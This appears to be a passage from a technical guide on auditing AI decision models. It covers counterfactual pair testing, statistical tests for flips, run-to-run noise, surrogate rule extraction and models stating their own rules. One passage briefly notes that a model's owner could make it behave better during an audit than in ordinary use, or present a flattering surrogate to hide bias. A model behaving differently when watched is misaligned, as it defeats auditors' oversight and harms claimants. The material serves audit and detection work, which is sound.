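A developer who finds a missing condition may want to retrain the model on cases that depend on it, as Bench-Capon did. Han and colleagues tested this approach on a Korean language model with 27 billion parameters. They gave the model a written company policy and had it choose one of seven actions, such as answering, using a tool, asking for confirmation or refusing. They added pairs of training cases that differed in one decisive fact and covered three of the policy's distinctions. As a control, they trained other copies of the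 model on the same amount of randomly chosen material. A hidden program computed the correct action for each of the 300 test cases.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the targeted training improved accuracy by 17.5 points on whether to answer or use a tool, and by 20.0 points on whether to use a tool or first ask for confirmation. Accuracy on the third distinction, about missing information, rose by only 2.2 points, but the control models already scored 80% there. The researchers deliberately left a fourth distinction, between refusing and passing the case to a human, out of the added training. Accuracy on that distinction rose by 4.4 points, too little to rule out chance.

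Targeted training brought no detectable benefit when the models could reason before deciding. A separate comparison, which used a different way of reading the decision, gave these results over all 300 cases:

| Added training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.1% | 88.7% |
| Targeted | 75.2% | 86.9% |

The small deficit for targeted training in the last column is not reliable, because its direction varied across the three pairs of training runs. Han and colleagues conclude that targeted training and reasoning partly substitute for each other, but the evidence for this was no longer statistically clear when they had the same scenarios rewritten. The targeted data also contained over three times as many examples of tool use, which may account for some of the gain.

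Targeted retraining seems most useful for models that decide without reasoning, which organisations often choose because they are faster and cheaper. After retraining, the checker should test every condition again, including those the new data did not cover, and measure ordinary accuracy too. These tests need new cases because a model may have memorised the old ones.

### Conditions missing from the list

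Dedicated sets and sweeps test only the conditions that someone has listed. A checker who overlooks the exception for claimants absent from the UK will give every test claimant a UK address, and the model will pass whether or not it applies the exception.

Software can propose conditions to test, but it misses some. Lin and colleagues had a language model compile a list of conditions from the agent's replies, since refusals often include a condition. To evaluate the method, they changed one passage of the policy at a time. The tests detected all eight changes in an airline agent but only four of eight in a retail agent. The missed changes included one to the accepted reasons for cancelling an order.

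A rule the model has added is harder still to anticipate, because it appears nowhere in the policy. Testing may reveal it if the cases happen to vary the fact it depends on. The dedicated sets in the replication included the 52 meaningless facts, so a network that refused claimants because of one of them would have turned down some qualified people for no apparent reason. But if every test form is dated on a Monday, the tests won't reveal that the model refuses every claim dated on a Friday.

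## Changing one fact that should not matter

To test whether a model refuses claims because of the weekday on the form, a checker can take a claim dated on a Monday, change the date to the Friday of the same week, and run both versions, which are called a counterfactual pair. If the decision changes, the model has applied a condition that is not in the policy.

A checker can use such a pair without knowing the correct verdict. If the policy gives both versions the same single verdict and the model's decision flips, at least one of the two decisions is a divergence. Pairs are also useful where the policy leaves the verdict open, as for the claimant who spends alternate months in Spain. Neither an award nor a refusal is a divergence there. But if the model awards the benefit on Monday and refuses it on Friday, it is deciding by the date, which the policy gives no weight.

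### Choosing the fact

The checker should confirm that the fact is irrelevant for the particular claimant. Sex doesn't matter for a claimant of 70, but at 62 a woman meets the age condition and a man does not. Changing the date can also matter, if the claimant is 59 on one date and 60 on the other.

A language model can help to propose facts to test, including some, such as tone, that few people would think of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model read 30 cases from each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) and suggest what might sway a decision. The language model then edited hundreds of cases or more to create the pairs. In the loan task, the approval rate of one tested model, Gemma 3 27B, was 4.4 percentage points higher when the tone was formal and 4.8 points higher when the text suggested good English.

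### Counting the flips

Suppose the checker runs 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| | Friday version awarded | Friday version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Monday version awarded | 480 | 30 |
| Monday version refused | 10 | 480 |

McNemar's test asks whether the flips lean in one direction. It ignores the 960 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If the date had no effect, each of the other 40 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

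(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10.

A value this large would occur by chance about two times in a thousand (*p* ≈ 0.002), so the model very probably treats Friday claims worse.

The usual formula is an approximation. An exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of the observed split and every more uneven one, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found it too cautious and recommends the "mid-*p*" version, which gives the observed split half weight. In one of the paper's examples, with 16 flips one way and 6 the other, the approximate, exact and mid-*p* versions gave *p*-values of 0.033, 0.053 and 0.035. A checker who tests many facts needs a stricter threshold, because at the 5% level about one irrelevant fact in twenty will look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues divided 5% by the number of facts they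 tested.

If the 40 flips had split 20 and 20, the statistic would be 0, but 4% of the decisions would still have changed with the date. If the model always gives the same answer to the same claim, the date must have caused every one of those changes. For example, changing the date might help the spouses of in-patients and hurt the spouses of out-patients. The checker should therefore report both the number of flips and their direction, and look for groups in which most flips go in the same direction.

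### Flips that would have happened anyway

Many language models sometimes give different answers to the same claim. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical model ten times on identical input for each of sixteen invented patients. Two runs on the same patient disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. With a model like these, 40 flips in 1,000 pairs could be due entirely to random variation between runs.

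Subtracting the noise from the flip rate can hide a real effect. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that the model awards the benefit in the two versions of one claim. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the second disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the chance of a flip between the versions is the average of those two rates plus (*p* − *q*)².

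For example, suppose the chance of an award is 60% on Monday and 50% on Friday. The noise rates are 48% and 50%, which average 49%, and the chance of a flip is 50%. Changing the date from Monday to Friday lowers the chance of an award by ten percentage points but raises the flip rate only one point above the noise. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the fact. McNemar's test would detect this effect easily, because only the Monday version gets the award in 30% of pairs, and only the Friday version does in 20%. In 1,000 pairs, the expected counts of 300 and 200 give a statistic of 20.

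For that test, one run of each version is enough if every pair comes from a different claim. To say that the date decided a particular person's claim, the checker has to run both versions of that claim many times.

The noise can be only partly removed at its source. Turning off random sampling removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave conflicting answers 2.3% of the time. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the main model's noise. However, a checker who does this is testing a five-answer system, while the benefit office may be using only one answer.

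### What makes an edit valid

It is easy to change only a date, but rewriting a letter may add or remove a fact. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured how much this matters. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote 1,000 American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles that combined age, type of area, education and social status. Three systems then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

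When the same complaint was written in two styles, the decisions about money differed 2.6 to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. The average gaps between groups, such as college-educated and high-school styles, were all within half a percentage point, because most flips in one direction were offset by flips in the other, much like the split of 20 and 20.

The styles themselves explain little of this. One of the systems returns a probability for each remedy, so Priest could measure how far its answers moved on a scale from 0 to 1. They moved by 0.021 on average when the system scored the same text twice, by 0.091 between two models' rewrites in the same style, and by 0.092 between two models' rewrites in different styles. Almost any rewording would have had the same effect. A checker who compared one young-sounding letter with one old-sounding letter could easily mistake the effect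 of rewording for an effect of age. To avoid this, they should include control pairs in which the wording changes but the style does not.

Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, checked all the rewrites of 40 complaints for altered facts. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for a change that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Each caught at least 98% of the changes that Priest had made deliberately, but among the ordinary rewrites they mostly flagged different ones, and only 1.8% were flagged by both. Altered facts probably don't explain most of the flips, because excluding every rewrite that either model flagged lowered the disagreement only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini, one of the three systems. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, since 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's choices among the three remedies changed when it decided identical texts again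 on a later day.

An edited case should also be believable. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their proposed facts because a judging model found that the edits changed something else too. Some unlikely combinations still got through, such as a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. If a model treats that application differently, it may be reacting to the unusual combination rather than to the religion.

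A single name is a poor stand-in for a group, because the model may associate that name with something else. In their audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used two names for each combination of race and sex. They also cite research in which different ways of signaling the same group led to different conclusions about bias, including its direction.

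Finally, changing only one fact leaves that fact's proxies in place. If the checker changes a claimant's ethnicity but keeps the neighbourhood, the pair tests only whether the model uses ethnicity directly. Such a test can miss much of a disparity, as Barach (2026) found in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. A simple model trained on US census data, as a stand-in for a hiring system, selected women at 8% of the rate for men. Barach then set sex, race and age to the favoured group and corrected every decision that flipped. This raised the figure to 45%, still far below the 80% that US regulators use as a warning line. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which are correlated with sex. To test a proxy, the checker has to change the proxy itself, as *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) does with neighbourhoods in mortgage applications.

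### When the irrelevant fact is a past decision

Some organisations show a model similar past cases alongside the policy. If the model is told to apply the written criteria, the recorded outcomes of those cases should not decide the new one, particularly as some may be wrong. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using paraphrases of nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty.

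The researchers selected 65 borderline requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. For each request, the researchers wrote three near-copies that clearly deserve approval and three that clearly deserve denial. A guest who had no hot water for an entire winter stay deserves a refund, while guests who left the tap running for an hour do not. The researchers showed DeepSeek three near-copies of one kind as past cases and changed only the recorded outcomes. The table gives the share of borderline requests DeepSeek approved. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5%.

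| Outcome recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserve approval | Past cases that deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39.1 points on average. To test whether this made decisions depart from the written policy, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. Compared with its decisions without past cases, DeepSeek agreed with the judges 18.6 points less often when the recorded outcomes contradicted their answer and 20.5 points more often when the outcomes matched it. The judges found that the policy did not directly decide 35 of the 40 requests, so it may still allow many of the changed decisions, but it gave the model no reason to base them on past outcomes.

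Warnings helped only partly. In a run where the effect was 39.0 points, telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it to 29.1. Telling the model that the records might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome reduced the effect to 21.8.

Claude Haiku 5.5 (28.2 points), GPT-6 Luna (23.3) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (11.0) also followed the recorded outcomes. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the remaining three models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But an average near zero can again hide opposite shifts. With a second set of near-copies, "approve" outcomes raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because each condition had only three runs.

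In practice, a search program would choose the past cases. When the researchers used one and reversed every stored outcome, DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points towards the false outcomes. They still moved 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. An office's old mistakes could therefore influence its new decisions.

Past cases can influence a model's decisions even when their outcomes are hidden. In the "none shown" row, DeepSeek approved fewer requests after seeing strong cases than after seeing weak ones. All six Claude and GPT models did the same, by 13 to 41 points. The guest who had ten minutes of hot water may look less deserving next to one who had none.

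### When no decision changes

If the flip recurs when the checker reruns both versions, the decision on that claim depends on the fact. Barach points out that the method gives a concrete example of the change for every decision it flags, but does not guarantee finding every affected decision. In the hiring test, 8.0% of decisions flipped. Only 0.9 percentage points of that were candidates who were rejected but would have advanced, and the other 7.1 points were candidates who advanced but would have been rejected.

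A run of pairs without a flip is much weaker evidence. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a model as sensitive to a fact if even one possible pair flips. If 1% of possible pairs flip, a checker needs about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding a flip, by the same formula as for random cases. If 0.1% flip, the checker needs about 3,000. Random pairs can never rule out an even rarer sensitivity, however many the checker tests.

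Some explanations can shorten the search. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and bases its decision on whether the total is above or below zero. For each decision, the model's owner can supply the nearest case that would get the opposite one. Each fact differs between the two cases in proportion to its weight, so if sex is the same in both, its weight is zero and the model never uses it. Yadav and colleagues prove that this one query is enough to tell whether the model uses sex, provided that the explanation is honest and exact. For a decision tree, the owner can reveal the branches that led to each decision. One tree for predicting credit default used sex at 20 of its 1,030 nodes. Random testing took 905 queries on average to find a case where changing sex changed the decision, while a search that used the branches needed 54 to find sex in the tree. These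 shortcuts are not available for a language model that reads letters.

A checker is more likely to detect a bias by choosing borderline claims. A claimant with £1,000 in savings was a sensible starting point for a dedicated test set, but one with £2,950 may be more informative here, because even a slight bias against Fridays could change the decision. Decisions will usually flip more often on borderline claims than on ordinary ones, so the checker needs a separate random sample to estimate how many real claimants are affected.

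If the results still show no difference, the checker should report how large an effect the test could have missed. Young and Matthews compared 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of their 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction. For pain ratings, they could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid prescriptions, their smaller study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so they claim only that they detected no difference.

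A model that refused every claim would pass every pair test, so the checker should also change a fact that does matter, to confirm that the model responds to the case at all. Priest created two altered versions of each of 200 complaints. One added a documented bank error, and the other presented the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. Across systems, the gap between these two versions was 49 to 387 times the same system's largest gap between styles.

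## Fitting a readable rule set to the model's decisions

Dedicated test sets and counterfactual pairs check only the facts that someone decided to vary. To look for other rules, a checker can collect many of the model's decisions and fit a readable model, such as a decision tree or a scorecard, to them. This second model, called a surrogate, learns from the decisions the original model made, whether or not they were right. If the original model awards the hospital-visit benefit to women from age 45, a good surrogate will contain a cut-off at 45.

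The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same decision as the model:

fidelity = cases with the same decision / all cases tested.

The checker should calculate fidelity, the share of cases where the rule set matches the model's decision, on cases held back from the fitting. A rule set that repeats the model's mistakes can have high fidelity and low accuracy, and the checker is looking for those mistakes.

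*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) distinguishes methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs from methods that derive rules from its weights. Input-output methods work on any model the checker can query. Weight-based methods can be exact, but they require access to the weights and have only worked on small models.

### Growing a tree by querying the model

An ordinary tree-learning program finds the test that best separates awards from refusals, splits the cases by that test, and repeats this within each group. The groups soon become too small. Among 2,400 claimants with random facts, only about 34 meet the contributions, spouse, absence and capital conditions. If the model applies those four conditions, only these 34 can show how it uses age and distance.

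In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which avoids this shortage by having the network decide new cases. *X-TREPAN* (2015), a later extension, describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Record the network's decisions on the training cases.
2. Pick the group of cases whose split would increase the tree's fidelity most.
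3. If that group is too small, generate more cases that belong to it and have the network decide them.
4. Split the group by the test that best separates the network's decisions.
5. Return to step 2 until the tree reaches a set size.

TREPAN's tests can take the form "at least M of these N facts hold", as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) explains. The contributions condition (four of five years) takes one such test, while a tree that tests one year at a time needs 14 tests. The original method handles only two possible decisions, which is enough for an award or a refusal. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies the same idea to language models based on BERT, an early text model, and uses learning theory to estimate how many cases to query.

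Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generated the new cases more systematically. Their program first estimates how the real cases are distributed by dividing them into clusters and recording the average and spread of every fact in each cluster. Whenever it considers splitting a group, it draws new cases that belong to the group from this distribution and runs the model on them, which they call active sampling. Each split can therefore rest on as many cases as the checker is willing to run, however deep the tree grows.

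Their largest test used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict diabetes risk from 384 facts about each patient. They had only 404 patients for training, but drew samples of 1,000 invented patients and described the forest with a tree of 31 nodes. The forest predicted diabetes badly, but this did not matter because the tree was meant to describe the forest. In all twelve further comparisons, with up to 34 facts per case, their trees matched the model better than trees from a standard program did.

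The generated cases may be unrealistic, because the program draws each fact separately within a cluster. It might generate a 22-year-old claimant with a 40-year contributions record. If the model reads letters, the checker also has to turn every generated case into text, which carries the risks described for rewritten complaints.

### Deriving exact rules from the weights

Lal and Mithal's method, NN2Rules, converts a small network into a list of rules that gives the same decision on every possible input. They illustrate it with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. Its two hidden neurons calculate

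*n*₁ = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

*n*₂ = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5),

where each word stands for 1 if it describes the tomato and 0 if it does not. The network's verdict is "ripe" if *n*₁ + *n*₂ is at least 1.

| Tomato | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | Not ripe |
| Red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | Ripe |
| Yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | Not ripe |

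The network's rule is therefore "red, and either medium or big". In a larger network, the method works through the layers in order. For each neuron, it finds the combinations of facts that make the neuron's value positive, together with the formula for that value, and passes these to the next layer. The rules are the combinations that lead to a positive decision at the last layer.

Lal and Mithal ran this on networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons and six to nine facts per case. They also fitted simplified TREPAN trees, which learned from the network's decisions on the training cases and made no new queries. The table compares the size of the exact rule lists with the fidelity of the trees. A network error is a test case where the network's decision differed from the correct label.

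| Data | Possible cases | Exact rules | Tree's fidelity, all test cases | Tree's fidelity, network errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 182 | 95.1% | 38.5% |

The trees were less faithful on the network's errors in all four datasets. Lal and Mithal attribute this to sparse or noisy regions of the training data, where networks tend to err and a surrogate fitted to the same data has little to learn from. The drop for car ratings is large but imprecise because, judging from the percentages, the network seems to have made only 13 errors, of which the tree reproduced 5.

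Exact rules avoid this problem but are hard to use. A list of 12,802 rules is too long to read, and with only 1,728 possible cars, a checker could run the model on every one instead. Keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training case reduced the income list to 553 rules with 99.2% fidelity. The same cut left the nursery list with 98.5% fidelity overall but only 53.1% on the cases the network got wrong.

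A group of decision trees, such as a random forest, can also be converted exactly into a single tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 algorithm that finds the smallest tree that makes identical decisions. The algorithm can take impractically long to run, because there is no known fast way even to check whether one tree matches a whole group.

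### Rules for a language-model classifier

A tree needs named facts to split on, and a language model that reads a message has only text. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, obtain the facts from the model's internal states. Their method, published in August 2026, is the current one for language models that developers have fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. It has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on a text. At each word, translate the internal states of the middle and later layers into scores for the words in the model's own vocabulary, and keep the highest-scoring ones.
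2. Turn each vocabulary word into a yes-or-no variable, which is "yes" if the word is among those kept anywhere in the text. Leave out the category names and words from the prompt.
3. Rank the variables by how much their frequency differs between the classifier's positive and negative decisions, and keep the top few.
4. Fit one scorecard to the classifier's decisions, in which each variable adds or subtracts points and a total above zero means a positive decision.
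5. Freeze the scorecard and measure its fidelity on new texts.

Across six two-category tasks, a one-variable rule matched the classifier on 76.7% of new texts, and a 16-variable rule matched it on 88.8%. The table gives the 16-variable results. For comparison, it also gives the classifier's agreement with the correct labels and the results for scorecards built from words that appear in the text.

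| Task | Fidelity, internal variables | Fidelity, words in the text | Classifier's agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.3% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| Formality | 95.3% | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 61.0% | 85.5% |
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 69.8% | 94.5% |
| Sentiment | 84.3% | 62.3% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 66.3% | 88.8% |

The classifiers in this table have 0.8 billion parameters. On four of the tasks, the researchers also tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and models from other developers, and fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%.

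A variable's name is only a rough guide to its meaning. In about 90% of the instances where a variable was "yes", its name did not appear in the text. In one message, the classifier's states at the words "dark" and "shameless" produced the variable *hate*. When the researchers deleted those two words, the output of both the classifier and the scorecard changed to non-toxic, while deleting two random words changed neither. Across the six tasks, deleting the words behind the scorecard's most important variable moved the classifier in the predicted direction 12.5 percentage points more often than random deletions. The variables are therefore relevant to the decisions, but a platform would need to read the texts that produce *hate* before assuming that it matches the platform's own definition of hate speech.

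The 16-variable rule is weakest in the cases that matter most to a checker, where the classifier's decision differed from the correct label. There were 281 of these among the new texts, and the rule matched the classifier on only 66.2% of them. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but fitted the points to the correct labels, the rule still matched 63.7% of the classifier's errors. Most of the errors that the original rule reproduced may therefore be ones that any rule built from these variables would make on difficult texts. For three of the tasks, the correct labels also predicted the classifier's decisions better than the rule did. J-Miner gives a useful outline of what such a classifier responds to, but it can't serve as a list of divergences.

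### Rules written from decision records

Another approach is to ask a language model to write down the rules behind a file of past decisions. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Trace2Policy*, using the decisions of human auditors at a large delivery company who rule on appeals about damaged parcels. A language model wrote 62 rules from 476 recorded decisions. On 111 cases, five models matched the auditors an average of 69.2% of the time with the rules and 70.3% without any rules.

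The researchers then improved the rules over eight rounds. In each round, they ran the rules on cases with known outcomes, sorted the errors into missing, wrong and conflicting rules, and made corrections. They kept a correction only if it did not cause errors in cases the rules had previously got right. One error arose because the company's system displays the current liability code, which the auditor may have just changed, so a rule that used the code as evidence was partly based on the auditor's decision. A benefit office could have the same problem if its system marks a contributions record "incomplete" after a refusal. Rules fitted to those files would appear to show that the model tests contributions, even if it had refused the claim for another reason.

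After the eight rounds and further additions during 22 days of use, the company ran the rules as an ordinary program. It scored 77.3% on 1,462 held-out cases. Approving every appeal would have scored 76.6%, a difference within the margin of error, although the program did identify some of the appeals that auditors rejected. The experiment concerned people's decisions, but plausible rules fitted to a model's decisions may also be no more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and only a test on new cases will show whether they are.

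### Many rules fit the same records

Even rules that match every record can be wrong. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (November 2026), O'Hare invented a rule for accepting spacecraft parts and three organisations, each with records showing where the rule is wrong for its own parts. O'Hare had planted the true exceptions, so could check any proposed correction on all 124,416 parts an organisation could have. Two language models each proposed a correction that fitted every record. Both corrections left out whether the part had flown before, and each was wrong on 1,575 parts.

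That is 1.3% of the possible parts. By the formula in the section on dedicated test sets, a random sample of 30 parts would miss an error of this size about two times in three. A sample of about 235 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected part.

In a small follow-up, O'Hare let a model revise its proposed rule whenever a program found a mismatch with the records. The first proposal matched every record, so the model made no revisions. On the full set of parts, that proposal made 2,517 errors, while the published rule it was supposed to correct made 2,394. This was a single trial, but it shows that checking a rule against the records it came from can miss its errors.

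Many rules can fit the same records but disagree on other cases, a problem called underdetermination. In the earlier example, the model grants the benefit from age 60 to both sexes. If the office's files contain no men aged 60 to 64 who meet the other conditions, the written policy and the model's actual rule both fit the files perfectly. A tree-learning program may pick the rule without sex because it is simpler, and a person who knows the policy may pick the written one because it is familiar, but the files don't favor either rule. The checker can find out which one the model applies by running one claim from an otherwise qualified man of 62.

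This suggests a general procedure in which the checker fits several surrogates, finds cases on which they disagree, and has the model decide those cases. Repeated fitting does produce different surrogates. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of corresponding nodes were identical with samples of 2,000 generated patients, and 67% with samples of 20,000. Trees with different nodes can still make the same decisions, so these figures may exaggerate the disagreement. The rules that language models state can also vary. In O'Hare's study, a leading model received the same records twice and gave identical answers on the test cases, but it stated two rules that differed on 450 possible parts.

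When several rules fit the records equally well, O'Hare's program chooses the one that changes the fewest of the published rule's decisions. This is sensible for correcting a rule that is mostly right, but a checker who broke ties this way would favour the conclusion that the model complies with the policy.

### High fidelity can hide a divergence

The written policy can itself serve as a surrogate, and its fidelity is then how often the model agrees with it. For Bench-Capon's first networks, this was about 99% on ordinary cases, although the networks had missed two of the policy's six conditions. A surrogate's fidelity on ordinary cases therefore means little until the checker compares it with the policy's own fidelity.

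The score on a dedicated test set is more informative. On the age set, the networks that Steging and colleagues trained on 2,400 ordinary cases agreed with the policy only about half the time, so the policy does not describe those networks well when the decision depends on age. A surrogate that captured the networks' real behaviour would score well on this set too. The checker should also report fidelity separately for cases where the model and the reference policy disagree. Lal and Mithal, and Gao and colleagues, did this for cases where the model's output differed from the label.

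Fidelity can vary between groups of people too. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear formula to a network that predicts house prices in California. The formula accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions for homes in the middle and top of the income range, but only 29% for the lowest tenth. The network was trained only on the middle range, which may have made its behaviour at the bottom erratic. A model that decides benefit claims could easily have a similar weak spot, and average fidelity across all cases would hide it.

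A surrogate may also miss something important. In another of Eshbaugh's tests, a linear formula captured 92% of the variation in a network's predictions of medical costs. But it predicted the real costs much worse than the network did, so the 8% it missed mattered a good deal. It was also less accurate than a linear formula fitted directly to the real costs.

A surrogate's form limits the rules it can express. A scorecard adds up points for each fact, so it can't represent the distance condition, which reverses with the type of patient. If distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 miles and half the patients are in-patients, the best scorecard gets that condition right in 75% of cases. A decision tree can express it exactly. A checker who suspects that the model has an interaction like this wrong should not rely on a scorecard alone.

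### Matching decisions without matching reasons

A surrogate can make the same decisions as a model for different reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) calls agreement on decisions external fidelity and agreement on the process behind them internal fidelity. Internal fidelity is much harder to measure. A common method is to rank the facts by importance in both models and compare the rankings, but this measures it only indirectly.

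Gao and colleagues' results include a clear example of fidelity rising without the variables becoming a better record of the classifier's internal states. They trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the scorecard could run without the original classifier. One version learned only to predict the variables, and a second also learned from the classifier's verdicts. The second version had higher fidelity (93.3% against 91.1%) but reproduced the variables less accurately, getting all 16 right on only about 17% of texts. Its fidelity was higher because its errors tended to push the score towards the classifier's verdict.

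*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines models that make predictions from tables of data, sets a stricter standard with four tests. The surrogate must closely match the model's confidence levels, be nearly as accurate, and agree with the model on individual cases more often than chance would explain. It must also still match the model after researchers disable every component of the model except those specified in the surrogate. This last test requires access to the model's internals.

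A surrogate can correctly identify a divergence from the policy even if it misstates the model's reasons, because a divergence is a difference in decisions. The checker can confirm it by running the model on new cases. Matching the model's reasons becomes important when someone wants to repair the model or predict its decisions on cases unlike those tested. The section on comparing the recovered rules with the policy explains how a surrogate's errors limit the conclusions.

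### Surrogates supplied by the model's owner

An organisation under investigation may offer its own surrogate as an explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that many surrogates can have similar fidelity but differ in how fair they make the model look. The organisation can therefore present a flattering one, a practice researchers call fairwashing.

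In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved that the risk never disappears entirely if the model treats two groups unequally and the surrogate is imperfect. A simple case shows why. Let *p* be the model's approval rate for a group. Suppose the surrogate also approves a share *T* of the people the model approves, and wrongly approves a share *F* of those the model refuses. The surrogate's approval rate for the group is then

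*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* = *F* + *p*(*T* − *F*).

If *T* and *F* are the same for both groups, the surrogate's gap between the groups equals the model's gap multiplied by *T* − *F*. For example, if the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a surrogate with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1 approves 58% of men and 42% of women. The surrogate therefore shows a gap of 16 points instead of 20, even though nobody has manipulated anything.

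Their detection method compares *T* and *F* between the groups. An honest surrogate makes similar errors for both groups, while one chosen to hide a gap between them has to err in a different direction for each. The method combines the differences into a single score and flags the surrogate if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested it on data about criminal defendants, incomes and bank customers. In one test on the defendants' data, the score quadrupled when the apparent gap between groups fell by half.

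The method limits but does not prevent concealment by an owner who knows about the test. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that for one model with a real gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate with no apparent gap could pass at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, a surrogate had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points to pass. Honest owners would fail the test if the threshold were too strict, because any imperfect surrogate produces some difference between groups. The method also measures only differences in approval rates between two groups, so it would not reveal that a surrogate hides a missing condition.

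A checker who can query the model should fit their own surrogate, using cases the owner has not seen. Distill-and-Compare, described in the section on credit, takes this outside approach. The owner might still make the model behave better during an audit than in ordinary use. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) cites work showing that an auditor with private, labelled reference data can detect such manipulation. Past claimants can also help, because their decision letters record what the model did before anyone was checking.

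## Asking the model to state its own rule

A checker can also ask a language model what rule it applies. This takes much less work than fitting a surrogate to thousands of decisions, and the answer may include a condition that nobody thought to test. But the answer is itself model output and may not match the model's decisions, so the checker has to derive predictions from it and test them against those decisions.

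### From an answer to a test

For the hospital-visit benefit, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Start a new conversation with the model, using the settings it has when it decides claims.
2. Ask about one condition at a time, in terms that a test can contradict. "What is the most capital a claimant can have and still qualify?" is better than "How do you treat savings?"
3. Repeat each question several times, and keep all the answers.
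4. Write the answers as a rule, and work out what it predicts for cases the model has not seen.
5. Have the model decide those cases in separate conversations that do not contain the stated rule, and compare.

The repetition matters because a model's explanations can vary between identical runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The conversations are separate because a model that can see its earlier decisions can infer a rule from them, as an outsider could, and one that can see its stated rule may start to follow it or may decide differently. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) found that reading their self-descriptions moved models away from their usual choices.

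If the written policy is in the model's prompt, the model can answer by copying it. That answer is no evidence about the decisions.

### Reporting learned weights

Early models were poor at stating the rules they applied. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) taught models to sort texts by simple rules and then asked them to state those rules. GPT-3 failed to state 7 of the 10 rules even after further training on correct explanations, though GPT-4 did much better.

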